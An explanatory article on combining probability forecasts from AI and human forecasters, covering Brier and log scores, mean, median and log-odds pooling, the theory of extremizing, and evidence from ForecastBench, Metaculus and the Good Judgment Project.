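# Extremizing and weighting ensembles of AI forecasters whose members distort their confidence

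## Probability forecasts and the ways to combine them

A probability forecast expresses how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Forecasters rarely give the same number for the same yes-or-no question, but anyone acting on their forecasts needs a single one. Combining the forecasts into one is called forecast aggregation, or pooling. Statisticians have worked on it since at least the 1960s, according to the literature review in Peng, Luo and colleagues' *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026). It has become an everyday problem for users of AI because asking additional models costs so little.

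For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, which are the same for most purposes. When he asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, they gave 1% and 2.2%. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for that treaty would want to know which forecast to use, or what number between them.

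### What an AI forecaster consists of

Peng and colleagues define an AI forecaster as a model version together with its prompt and the information it receives, so the same model with a different prompt counts as a different forecaster. A *member* of an ensemble is likewise the combination of a model, prompt, search tools and settings.

The bots that the forecasting site Metaculus runs in its own tournaments are among the simplest AI forecasting systems. According to Metaculus, each bot searches the internet for news on the question and passes a summary to the model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, one that ends in Yes, and finally a percentage. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the five answers. Other systems do far more, and Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based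 Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, treat the difference as one of degree, ranging from a single prompt to agents that browse the open web.

Most serious AI forecasts already combine several forecasts before anyone pools them with others. In a survey of bot makers that Metaculus (2026) ran after its autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners combined several forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

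The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 0.50 scores 0.25.

A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should report honestly, and the proof takes two lines. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and r the one it reports. The expected score is

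p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reported probability r appears only in the first term, which is smallest when r = p. Misreporting adds an expected penalty equal to the square of the distance between the report and the belief, so a forecaster who believes 0.80 and reports 0.70 loses 0.01 per question on average. A modest outside reward for shading the forecast could easily outweigh a penalty that small.

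Statisticians call any score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Another is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, for which higher is better. The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.90 gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who said 0.99 gets 0.98, only a little worse. Their log scores are −2.3 and −4.6, and a forecaster who said 1.00 gets minus infinity.

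*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 0.33 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22, but its forecasts would not have distinguished one question from another. A forecast also needs to favor some outcomes over others, which Xu and colleagues call sharpness, and proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness.

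### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks that use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that for one of them this removes the risk that a model saw the answer in training.

That benchmark is ForecastBench. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. Models are compared with a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely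 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the panel. Cassi's system splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and runs several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and writes the final forecast. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

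Two objections deserve some weight. The first is that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the institute covers the years since with a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, the company that organizes superforecasters, calls this a race against a snapshot in its reply, *Not So Fast*. The second is that ForecastBench supplies the current market price on market questions. A forecaster that repeated the price would tie with it, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent skill. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the market price by August 11. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

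Metaculus' benchmark, FutureEval, avoids both problems because it recruits new forecasts from people each season and hides them from the bots. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten "Pros", forecasters Metaculus picks for their track records. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. A score of −20 means that the bot team gave that outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports bot team scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 score is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still look slightly stronger than individual bots, since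 four Pros finished above every bot.

A bot also led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, on August 20, and bots held three of the top five places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies in the field. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the stronger claim that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. It is safer for now to claim only parity, because the spring comparison used 99 questions, too few to establish a difference of a point or two in either direction.

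In the spring FutureEval results, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. Pooling a good bot with a few others therefore helps, but a large group of mostly weaker bots can outweigh it, at least when the team's forecast is the median, as it is for Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

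### Three averages of the same reports

Suppose three members report 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The *arithmetic mean* is their sum divided by three, or 0.733. The *median* is the middle report, 0.70.

The third common rule works on *log odds*, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6. Probabilities below 50% are negative, and certainty is infinitely far away. Log odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, where small differences often matter more. Alexander's two systems differed by 1.8 percentage points on colds and by only 1.2 on the treaty, but in log odds the gap was 0.25 on colds and 0.80 on the treaty.

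The *log-odds mean* averages the members' log odds and turns the result back into a probability. The three reports have log odds of 0.405, 0.847 and 2.197, whose average is 1.150. The odds are e^1.150, or about 3.16 to 1, and the probability is 3.16/4.16 = 0.760.

| Rule | Pool of 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Pool if the 0.90 becomes 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.733 | 0.071 | 0.538 | 0.763 |
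| Median | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.700 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.760 | 0.058 | 0.577 | 0.875 |

The rules differ most in the last column. When the most confident member's forecast rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the median doesn't change, the arithmetic mean rises by three points and the log-odds mean rises by more than eleven. The log-odds mean therefore makes good use of the member's information if it has any, but passes on much of the error if the member has misread the question. With this rule, a single report of exactly 1 would make the pooled forecast 1, whatever the others reported.

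Determining which of the three is best requires a record of outcomes, not just algebra. Under the Brier score, the better of two forecasts is, on average, the one closer to the true frequency. The log-odds mean therefore beats the arithmetic mean here if events with reports like these happen more than about 74.6% of the time, the midpoint between the two pools.

These averages can be adjusted in two ways. *Extremizing* moves the pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor d. For example, d = 1.5 turns 0.760 into 0.85. The argument for extremizing is that an average tends to be closer to 0.5 than the members' combined information warrants. *Weighting* assigns each member a weight w, so that some members influence the average more than others. For example, doubling the weight of the member who said 0.90 raises the log-odds mean to 0.80.

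### Belief and report

All of these rules combine the probabilities that members state, which may not be the ones we would most like to pool. A forecaster's *belief* is the probability that best reflects its own information, and its *report* is the probability it states. For a language model, "belief" means only the probability that best fits its documents and training, and implies nothing about an inner life. The model may report a different probability at the end of its answer.

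*Hedging* means reporting a probability closer to 0.5, or to the other forecasters' probabilities, than the one believed. *Exaggerating* means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one believed. The *reporting slope* b is the reported log odds divided by the believed log odds, so an undistorted report has b = 1. A forecaster who believes 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) reports 0.67 (2 to 1) if b = 0.5 and 0.94 (16 to 1) if b = 2.

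The slope can matter more than the choice of average. If all three members in the example hedge with b = 0.5, their reports correspond to beliefs of 0.69, 0.84 and 0.99, with a log-odds mean of 0.91. If they all exaggerate with b = 2, the same reports correspond to beliefs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, with a log-odds mean of 0.64.

A single slope cannot describe every distortion, though. A member that believes 0.60, sees the others at 0.90 and reports 0.75 is hedging towards the crowd, but its slope of 2.7 looks like exaggeration. Metaculus found that 38% of the autumn 2025 winners kept their bots' forecasts between a fixed minimum and maximum. A single slope cannot describe this either, because the limits lower a forecast of 0.99 but don't change one of 0.70.

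The slope also doesn't show why a report is off. A model that states 0.90 for events with a probability of 0.75 given its information may be doing as well as it can and still be overconfident, which is honest miscalibration. Training can cause this, and a prompt might too (the Metaculus prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo). But if a developer's bot arrives at a well-calibrated 0.75 and the developer submits 0.90 because only first place pays, that is deliberate misreporting. The slope is 2 in both cases, and a table of past forecasts and outcomes would look the same.

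The two cases differ when the incentives change. If the organizer starts paying every entrant by Brier score, the developer has a reason to go back to 0.75, while the overconfident model keeps giving 0.90 until someone retrains it or corrects its output. If the organizer instead announces that it will shrink every report towards 50% before pooling, the model's answers don't change, but the developer can submit 0.97 to compensate.

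## Why an average of forecasts is often too cautious

Even when every member reports exactly what it believes, the average of their forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to random error and missing information.

Random errors in the members' forecasts make their arithmetic mean too cautious when the right probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95, and three members err by −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log odds, so they report 0.81, 0.95 and 0.99. The mean is 0.92 because the errors don't cancel: a forecast can be up to 95 percentage points too low but only five too high. When the evidence supports 0.50, the same errors give 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, and the mean is right.

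In this example the median and the log-odds mean are both 0.95. Baron and colleagues say that the median avoids the effect and that the log-odds mean "arguably" does. The qualifier is fair, because the log-odds mean avoids the effect only if errors are symmetric in log odds, and real errors may not be. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, describe this symmetry as the usual modeling assumption behind the log-odds mean.

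The deeper problem is that each forecaster has only part of the group's evidence. A forecaster with partial evidence is right to stay near 0.5, but the group has more to go on. Suppose ten members each forecast 0.60. If they all rely on the same article, 0.60 is the right forecast for the group too. If the question starts at even odds and each member relies on independent evidence, their odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The mean, the median and the log-odds mean are all 0.60 in both cases.

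So the second reason also applies to other kinds of average. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows more generally that, if forecasters use their information accurately, a rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast never makes full use of what they know in practice. The first reason applies mainly to the arithmetic mean, so a factor fitted to arithmetic means will probably be too large for medians or log-odds means. Baron and colleagues correct the mean and the median with the same function but different settings, and suggest that comparing the two can help separate the effects.

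### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of two or more different, individually calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the result to forecasts of any single number.

An example from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the published version of their earlier paper, makes the result easy to check. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws one at random, and the question is whether it has two heads. Two forecasters each see one flip. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, and one who sees tails should say 0. Both are calibrated. If they see different flips of the same coin,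 there are three cases:

| Flips | Reports | Average | Correct probability given both flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One head, one tail | 2/3 and 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average of 0.67 should have been 0.80, and an average of 0.33 should have been 0. Both averages are too close to the base rate of 50%. If the forecasters had instead seen the same flip come up heads, the right answer would have been 2/3. Two reports of 2/3 look the same in both cases, so whoever combines them needs to know whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

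The general argument is about variance. Let y be the outcome (0 or 1). A calibrated forecast p has Cov(p, y) = Var(p), which means that the event becomes one point more frequent, on average, for each point that p rises. Now take a weighted average m of calibrated forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1. Then

Cov(m, y) = Σ wᵢVar(pᵢ) = Var(m) + Σ wᵢwⱼVar(pᵢ − pⱼ),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of members. That sum is positive whenever members with positive weight sometimes disagree. The covariance is then larger than the variance of m, so the event becomes more than one point more frequent for each point that the average rises. The more the members disagree, the more cautious their average is.

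The median has a similar weakness. Satopää and Ungar show that the best combination of calibrated forecasts must vary across questions at least as much as the most variable of those forecasts, because it uses at least as much information. But averages and medians tend to reduce variation.

All of this depends on the members being calibrated. If they are overconfident, their overconfidence can offset the average's caution, and the plain average may need no correction or may need to be made less extreme.

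### How far to push

The theorem gives a direction but no amount. A simple symmetric case gives one, on the log-odds scale.

In a simple model, k equally well-informed members forecast an event with a prior probability of 50%. Member i receives a signal xᵢ, which equals μ plus noise if the event will happen and −μ plus noise if it won't. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and any two members' noise has correlation ρ given the outcome.

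A member with only its own signal compares how likely that signal is under each outcome. With a 50% prior, its log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves:

ℓᵢ = [(xᵢ + μ)² − (xᵢ − μ)²] / 2σ² = 2μxᵢ/σ².

Because the members are interchangeable, the average signal x̄ contains everything that they jointly know about the outcome. It also equals μ or −μ plus Gaussian noise, but the noise has a smaller variance, σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Putting x̄ and this variance into the same formula gives the best pooled log odds:

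L = 2μx̄ × k / [σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)].

Since 2μx̄/σ² is the mean of the members' log odds, L is that mean multiplied by

**d = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).**

If the members' noise is independent (ρ = 0), d = k and their log odds add up. If the members have the same noise (ρ = 1), they are copies of one forecaster and d = 1. With three members and ρ = 0.5, d = 3/2 = 1.5. The last column of this table applies the three-member factor to the mean log odds of the earlier reports (0.60, 0.70 and 0.90).

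| ρ | d for k = 3 | d for k = 10 | Limit for large k | Pool of 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The correlation matters far more than the number of members, except when it is close to zero. At ρ = 0.8, going from three members to ten raises d only from 1.15 to 1.22, and no number of members can take it past 1.25. Five runs of a Metaculus bot's prompt all work from the same summary of the news, so their ρ should be high and their d barely above 1. (Measured correlations between different models come later.)

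Forecasters who see separate evidence may still not be independent given the outcome. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip, both get heads, and both put the chance of heads at 2/3. The right pooled answer is 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in the basket example. If the event is that the next flip comes up heads, the two earlier flips are not independent given the outcome, because all three depend on the same unknown bias. The correlation between the two flips given the outcome is 0.25, for which the formula gives d = 1.6. The exact ratio of the pooled log odds to each forecaster's log odds is 1.58, so the formula is accurate here even though coin flips are far from Gaussian.

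### Pushing away from the base rate

The derivation assumed that the question starts at 50%. Suppose instead that everyone starts from a base rate with log odds ℓ₀. Each member's log odds are then ℓ₀ plus whatever its own evidence adds, and only the evidence should be multiplied by d:

L = ℓ₀ + d × (mean ℓ − ℓ₀).

The pool therefore moves away from the base rate, which may take it towards 50%. Satopää and Ungar describe a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters evidently have some reason to think rain is more likely than usual. With d = 1.5, pushing the average away from the base rate gives 36%. Pushing it away from 50% gives 22%, which discards most of what the forecasters had learned.

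*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains the same correction as a way to avoid double counting. Each of k forecasts already includes the base rate, but the pooled forecast should include it only once. In the paper's model of k interchangeable experts, each expert gets a weight of 1/((k − 1)ρ + 1). The sum of these weights has the same form as d, and the base rate gets a negative weight, 1 − d. (Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' information before anyone knows the outcome, and the scale is not quite log odds, so the numbers do not carry over exactly.) The paper tests its methods on mortgages and used cars, where pushing forecasts away from 50% would make little sense because only 8.5% of the mortgages defaulted and 12.3% of the cars were defective.

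The two rules move a forecast in opposite directions when it lies between the base rate and 50%. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the base rate was 33%, so this applied to every pooled forecast between 33% and 50%.

A tournament's overall rate is still a crude starting point, since it is the same for a question about a coup as for one about a share price. The formula requires the probability the members would have given before seeing the evidence that differs among them. In a comment on a post by Jaime Sevilla, discussed below, Alex Mennen suggests estimating it either by taking the earlier pooled forecast on the same question or by asking a second group of calibrated forecasters who know little about the subject. For language models, one could ask the members to forecast without search. That would put some of what they all learned in training into ℓ₀, so that the pool doesn't multiply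 it by d.

### Partly overlapping information

The *partial-information model* of Satopää and colleagues describes who knows what in more detail than a single correlation can. It represents all the evidence about an event as a line of length 1, made up of tiny pieces for and against. The event happens if the pieces in favor outweigh the pieces against. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the line, adds up the pieces there and reports the probability that the whole line has a positive total. Forecasters disagree only because they see different parts of the line. A forecaster with δ = 0 always reports 50%, and one with δ = 1 is always certain and always right.

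Suppose each of k forecasters has the same share δ, and any two have a fraction λ of that share in common. The best pool then multiplies the average forecast by

γ√((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = k/(1 + (k − 1)λ).

The multiplier applies on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds but based on the bell curve. γ has the same form as d, with overlap in place of correlation. For three forecasters who share half their information, γ is 1.5. The full multiplier is 1.54 if each has a tenth of all the evidence and 1.69 if each has three tenths. The multiplier grows with δ because well-informed forecasters with different information can together nearly know the answer.

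Satopää and colleagues also compare the average with the forecast of an imaginary oracle who has all the forecasters' information. The ideal multiplier varies by question and can take any value, even a negative one. But unless all the forecasters have the same information, it is above 1 more often than not. This supports a small push as a default, but it is much weaker support for a large one. The researchers expect the right amount to rise with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to fall with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the problem.

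One can estimate the model's δ and λ from the forecasts alone, without waiting for outcomes, because well-informed forecasters give more extreme probabilities and forecasters with overlapping information give similar ones. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the forecasts are calibrated. A member that exaggerates its confidence would look well informed, and members that hedge towards one another would appear to have overlapping information. The 2014 version of the paper acknowledges that experiments have often found experts to be poorly calibrated, and leaves the problem for later work.

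### Where the square root of 3 comes from

Many users of these methods don't know how much their forecasters' information overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden ask which factor is safest for them. They imagine an adversary who knows the pooling rule and picks the pattern of information that makes it perform worst. Someone with all the forecasters' information could improve on the base rate by some amount, measured by squared error. The rule's score is the share of that improvement it achieves.

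Without some restriction, the adversary can always choose a case in which no rule for combining forecasts helps. For example, two forecasters might each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and be asked whether the bits differ. Together they know the answer, but each can only say 50%, and no rule can recover the answer from two reports of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call *projective substitutes*. For any two groups of forecasters, if the first group predicts what the second would forecast, telling both groups one more forecaster's signal must never make that prediction worse. Roughly, this means that additional information has diminishing returns. They also assume that the forecasters report honestly and that the person combining the forecasts knows the base rate.

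Under these conditions they take the arithmetic mean and multiply its distance from the base rate by

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows. With five forecasters, the rule guarantees 41% of the possible improvement, compared with 34% for the plain average. With two, it guarantees 76%, which is provably the most any rule can guarantee.

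The factor stays small because it has to work for very different groups. The best factor would be k if each forecaster had an independent signal and the quantity to forecast were the sum of the signals, but 1 if they all had the same signal. A very large factor would make the forecast badly wrong when the signals are the same. In the formula from the symmetric case, the Neyman–Roughgarden factors correspond to a ρ of about 0.55 to 0.58, whatever the number of forecasters. This comparison is rough because the two formulas work on different scales, but it suggests that √3 is too large for members whose noise is more highly correlated than that.

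The theorem is about forecasts of numerical quantities, such as next year's economic growth, and the paper sets aside methods designed for probabilities as "not our setting". The theorem still covers arithmetic means of probabilities, because a probability is the expected value of an outcome coded as 0 or 1, but the adjusted average can fall below 0 or above 1. If the base rate is 50%, multiplying the average's distance from it by √3 turns 0.60 into 0.67, which is reasonable, but turns 0.90 into 1.19, which would have to be cut back to 1. The theorem does not cover averages of log odds.

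Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied the extremizing factor to log odds and said that this was his own extension. Neyman, who read a draft, warned him that it took liberties with the theory, that the meaning of a "prior" was unclear in this setting, and that users should ultimately choose the factor from data. In a comment on the post, Neyman also suspected that forecasters who agree closely call for less extremizing, because they probably share more information.

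Sevilla tested the rule on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. With each forecast weighted by how recent it was, the log-odds mean had a Brier score of 0.116. Pushing it away from 50% by the Neyman–Roughgarden factor lowered the score to 0.111, and pushing it away from 36%, the share of those questions that resolved Yes, lowered it to 0.106. Sevilla notes that the last figure is slightly misleading, because nobody knew that share in advance, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time. Using 36% instead of 50% improved the score about as much as extremizing from 50% did.

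Work on AI forecasting has since adopted √3 without most of the theorem's conditions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that makes ten forecasts per question, uses √3 to scale log odds and credits Neyman and Roughgarden. In the final system, another model reconciles the ten forecasts into one, which is then adjusted by *Platt scaling*. This method multiplies a forecast's log odds by a slope, here √3, and can also add a constant. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applies the same slope to the mean of a language-model ensemble. Both push forecasts away from 50%, whatever the base rate. Even if its conditions held, the theorem would give a factor of 1.62 for ten forecasts and 1 for a single forecast. The slope helped in the first study and slightly hurt in the second, as a later section describes. For language models, √3 is a conventional guess whose main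 merit is that nobody tuned it to the benchmark.

### When the pool should be less extreme than the average

Sometimes the best combined forecast is closer to the base rate than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues call moving the average toward the base rate "anti-extremizing", and show that it can be right even when every expert is honest and calibrated. This usually happens when the experts share information that the person combining their forecasts doesn't have.

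One of their examples concerns a borrower who may default on a loan. Every default rate is equally likely at first, so the base rate is 50%. Two experts each know what happened to two earlier borrowers, one of whom they both know about. The first expert knows of two defaults and gives a probability of 0.75. The second knows of one default and one repayment and gives 0.50. The average is 0.625. But the shared borrower must have defaulted, since both of the first expert's borrowers did, so both forecasts count the same default. Together the experts know of three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the correct probability is 0.60 and the average is too extreme. If they had known of four different borrowers, three of whom defaulted, the correct probability would have been 0.67 and the average would have been too cautious.

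When the same two experts agree, their average needs the opposite correction. If both say 0.75, all three borrowers defaulted and the correct probability is 0.80, so no single extremizing factor can correct the average in both cases.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also find cases with no shared information. In their example with Gaussian signals, the base rate is about 19%. Suppose one expert says 36% and the other says 5%. The arithmetic mean is 20.5%, slightly above the base rate, but their formula gives 15%, which is below it. The 5% report is stronger evidence against the event than the 36% report is for it, and the arithmetic mean understates this because it measures distance in percentage points. The log-odds mean of the two reports is already 14.7%, so a case like this is more an argument against the arithmetic mean than for caution.

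These exceptions apply to particular combinations of reports, so they don't overturn the variance argument, which is about the average over many questions. If the members are calibrated and sometimes disagree, the best single factor for moving their arithmetic mean away from the base rate is always above 1. So if the factor fitted to a long record of outcomes is clearly below 1, shared information can't be the explanation. The members must be miscalibrated, most likely because they report more confidence than their evidence supports.

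## Extremizing in human forecasting tournaments

Most of the evidence that extremizing works comes from one collection of forecasts about world politics. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, sponsored four tournaments in which five university teams recruited forecasters and combined their probabilities, competing for the lowest Brier score. The Good Judgment Project won every year by a wide margin, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by project members Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. The project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

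*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The 199 questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts at any time. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in teams, with or without a 45-minute course in probability. After the first year, it put the top 2%, the first superforecasters, into elite teams, and they beat every other group.

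The project's pooling recipe had three ingredients. It discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records or more effort behind their forecasts, and extremized the result. If ℓᵢ is forecaster i's latest log odds and wᵢ the weight for recency, accuracy and effort, the pooled log odds are

L = d × Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ,

with d estimated from data. Mellers and Tetlock's group say that this recipe beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%. That figure is a best case for all three ingredients together, so it can't be credited to extremizing.

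Extremizing succeeded even though the individual volunteers were overconfident. When they forecast 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Their overconfidence apparently came mostly from random error, which can make a forecaster overconfident because some very high forecasts are high only by accident. Averaging removes much of this error, but it would not remove a tendency to exaggerate that every volunteer shared.

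### How much extremizing added

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) gave extremizing a statistical basis. In its model, each expert's log odds equal the correct log odds divided by a constant, plus random error that averages to zero. Averaging the experts' log odds removes most of the error, and multiplying by the constant undoes the division. The constant is the extremizing factor d, the only parameter. In a test on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, this method beat several widely used alternatives.

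Sixty-nine events are too few to estimate d precisely, though. Sevilla quotes the paper's interval for the best factor as 1.16 to 3.92. A factor of 1.16 moves a pooled forecast of 0.70 to 0.73, while a factor of 3.92 moves it to 0.97.

Powell, Satopää and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, using 462 Good Judgment questions with about 500 forecasters each. About 20% of the events happened. Their extremized mean takes the arithmetic mean, converts it to log odds, multiplies by a factor and adds a constant. They fitted the factor and the constant on nine tenths of the questions, scored the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had scored every question.

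| Rule | Average Brier score | Standard deviation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Mean of the middle fifth of forecasts (close to the median) | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| Log-odds mean, not extremized | 0.063 | 0.117 |
| Extremized arithmetic mean | 0.061 | 0.169 |
| Mean of the five forecasters with the best records | 0.054 | 0.133 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 | 0.159 |

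With a fitted factor of about 3.4, extremizing cut the arithmetic mean's score by almost 40%. But the plain log-odds mean, which involves no fitting to outcomes, achieved nearly all of that. The remaining difference is 0.002. Given the two standard deviations, its standard error is at least 0.0024 however closely the two rules' scores move together, so 462 questions can't separate them. On these data, someone who already averages log odds has little reason to switch to an extremized arithmetic mean. (The comparison doesn't include an extremized log-odds mean, which might have done better than either.)

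The log-odds mean also depends on an easily overlooked choice about how to treat forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. Powell and colleagues moved them to 0.0005 and 0.9995. Suppose a quarter of the crowd says 0% and everyone else says 10%. The arithmetic mean is 7.5%, while the log-odds mean is 2.8% with those limits and just under 6% with limits of 0.01 and 0.99. Setting the limits closer to 0 and 1 therefore works much like extremizing, and it gives people who carelessly forecast 0% or 100% a good deal of influence.

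Extremizing also makes the occasional wrong forecast worse. The extremized mean beat the arithmetic mean on about 85% of the questions, but its scores varied almost twice as much. The arithmetic mean was on the wrong side of 50% for about 9% of the questions, where moving it further from 50% makes the error larger.

### Looking for an informed minority

The skew-adjusted rule at the bottom of the table is meant to identify some of those misses in advance. Powell and colleagues start from the idea that often only a few people have conclusive evidence. If 5% of a crowd knows something decisive, its forecasts will sit far from the rest and stretch one tail of the distribution, which skewness measures. When the minority is small and far from the majority, skewness is roughly the minority's share times the cube of its distance from the majority, measured in the majority's standard deviations,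 so the cube root of skewness grows in proportion to that distance.

A crowd whose average is near 0 or 1 has skewed forecasts anyway, since there is more room on one side. So the researchers subtract the skewness of a standard bell-like distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 (a Beta distribution) with the same mean and variance. If m is the arithmetic mean of the forecasts and s the skewness left over, then

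pooled log odds = a + d × ln(m/(1 − m)) + c × s^(1/3).

A positive c moves the pool towards the minority, and a negative c moves it away. The fitted c was positive, so forecasters in the minority tended to have useful information in this tournament. Including c raised the factor d from 3.4 to 4.8, because the rule can extremize more when no minority disagrees. It also lowered the Brier score from 0.061 to 0.046 and raised the share of questions on which the pool was on the correct side of 50% from 91% to 95%. On 500 general-knowledge statements, with about 100 answers each, the Brier score fell by less, from 0.107 to 0.098.

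That is a large improvement for one extra parameter, but I would discount it a little if the 462 questions are not all separate events. Three questions appear twice in the paper's list of the 20 on which the two extremized rules differed most. One of them is whether Viktor Yanukovich would leave office in Ukraine before May 10, 2014. Powell and colleagues also suggest using the method with at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event, which rules out an ensemble of five or ten members.

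### Noise, bias and information

Brier scores can show that one pooling rule is more accurate than another, but not why. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model that divides a forecaster's error into three parts. The same group applied the model to pooling rules in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*.

Like the partial-information model, it assumes a hidden true total of all the signals for and against an event. Each forecaster's own total can also include irrelevant signals. *Information* is the covariance between the forecaster's total and the true one, *noise* is the rest of the variance in the forecaster's total, and *bias* is the difference between the two totals' averages. Variation in the forecasts that goes along with the outcomes counts as information, and the rest counts as noise. The researchers then treat a pooled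 forecast as if it came from one more forecaster and calculate how much of its advantage over a typical individual comes from each of the three parts.

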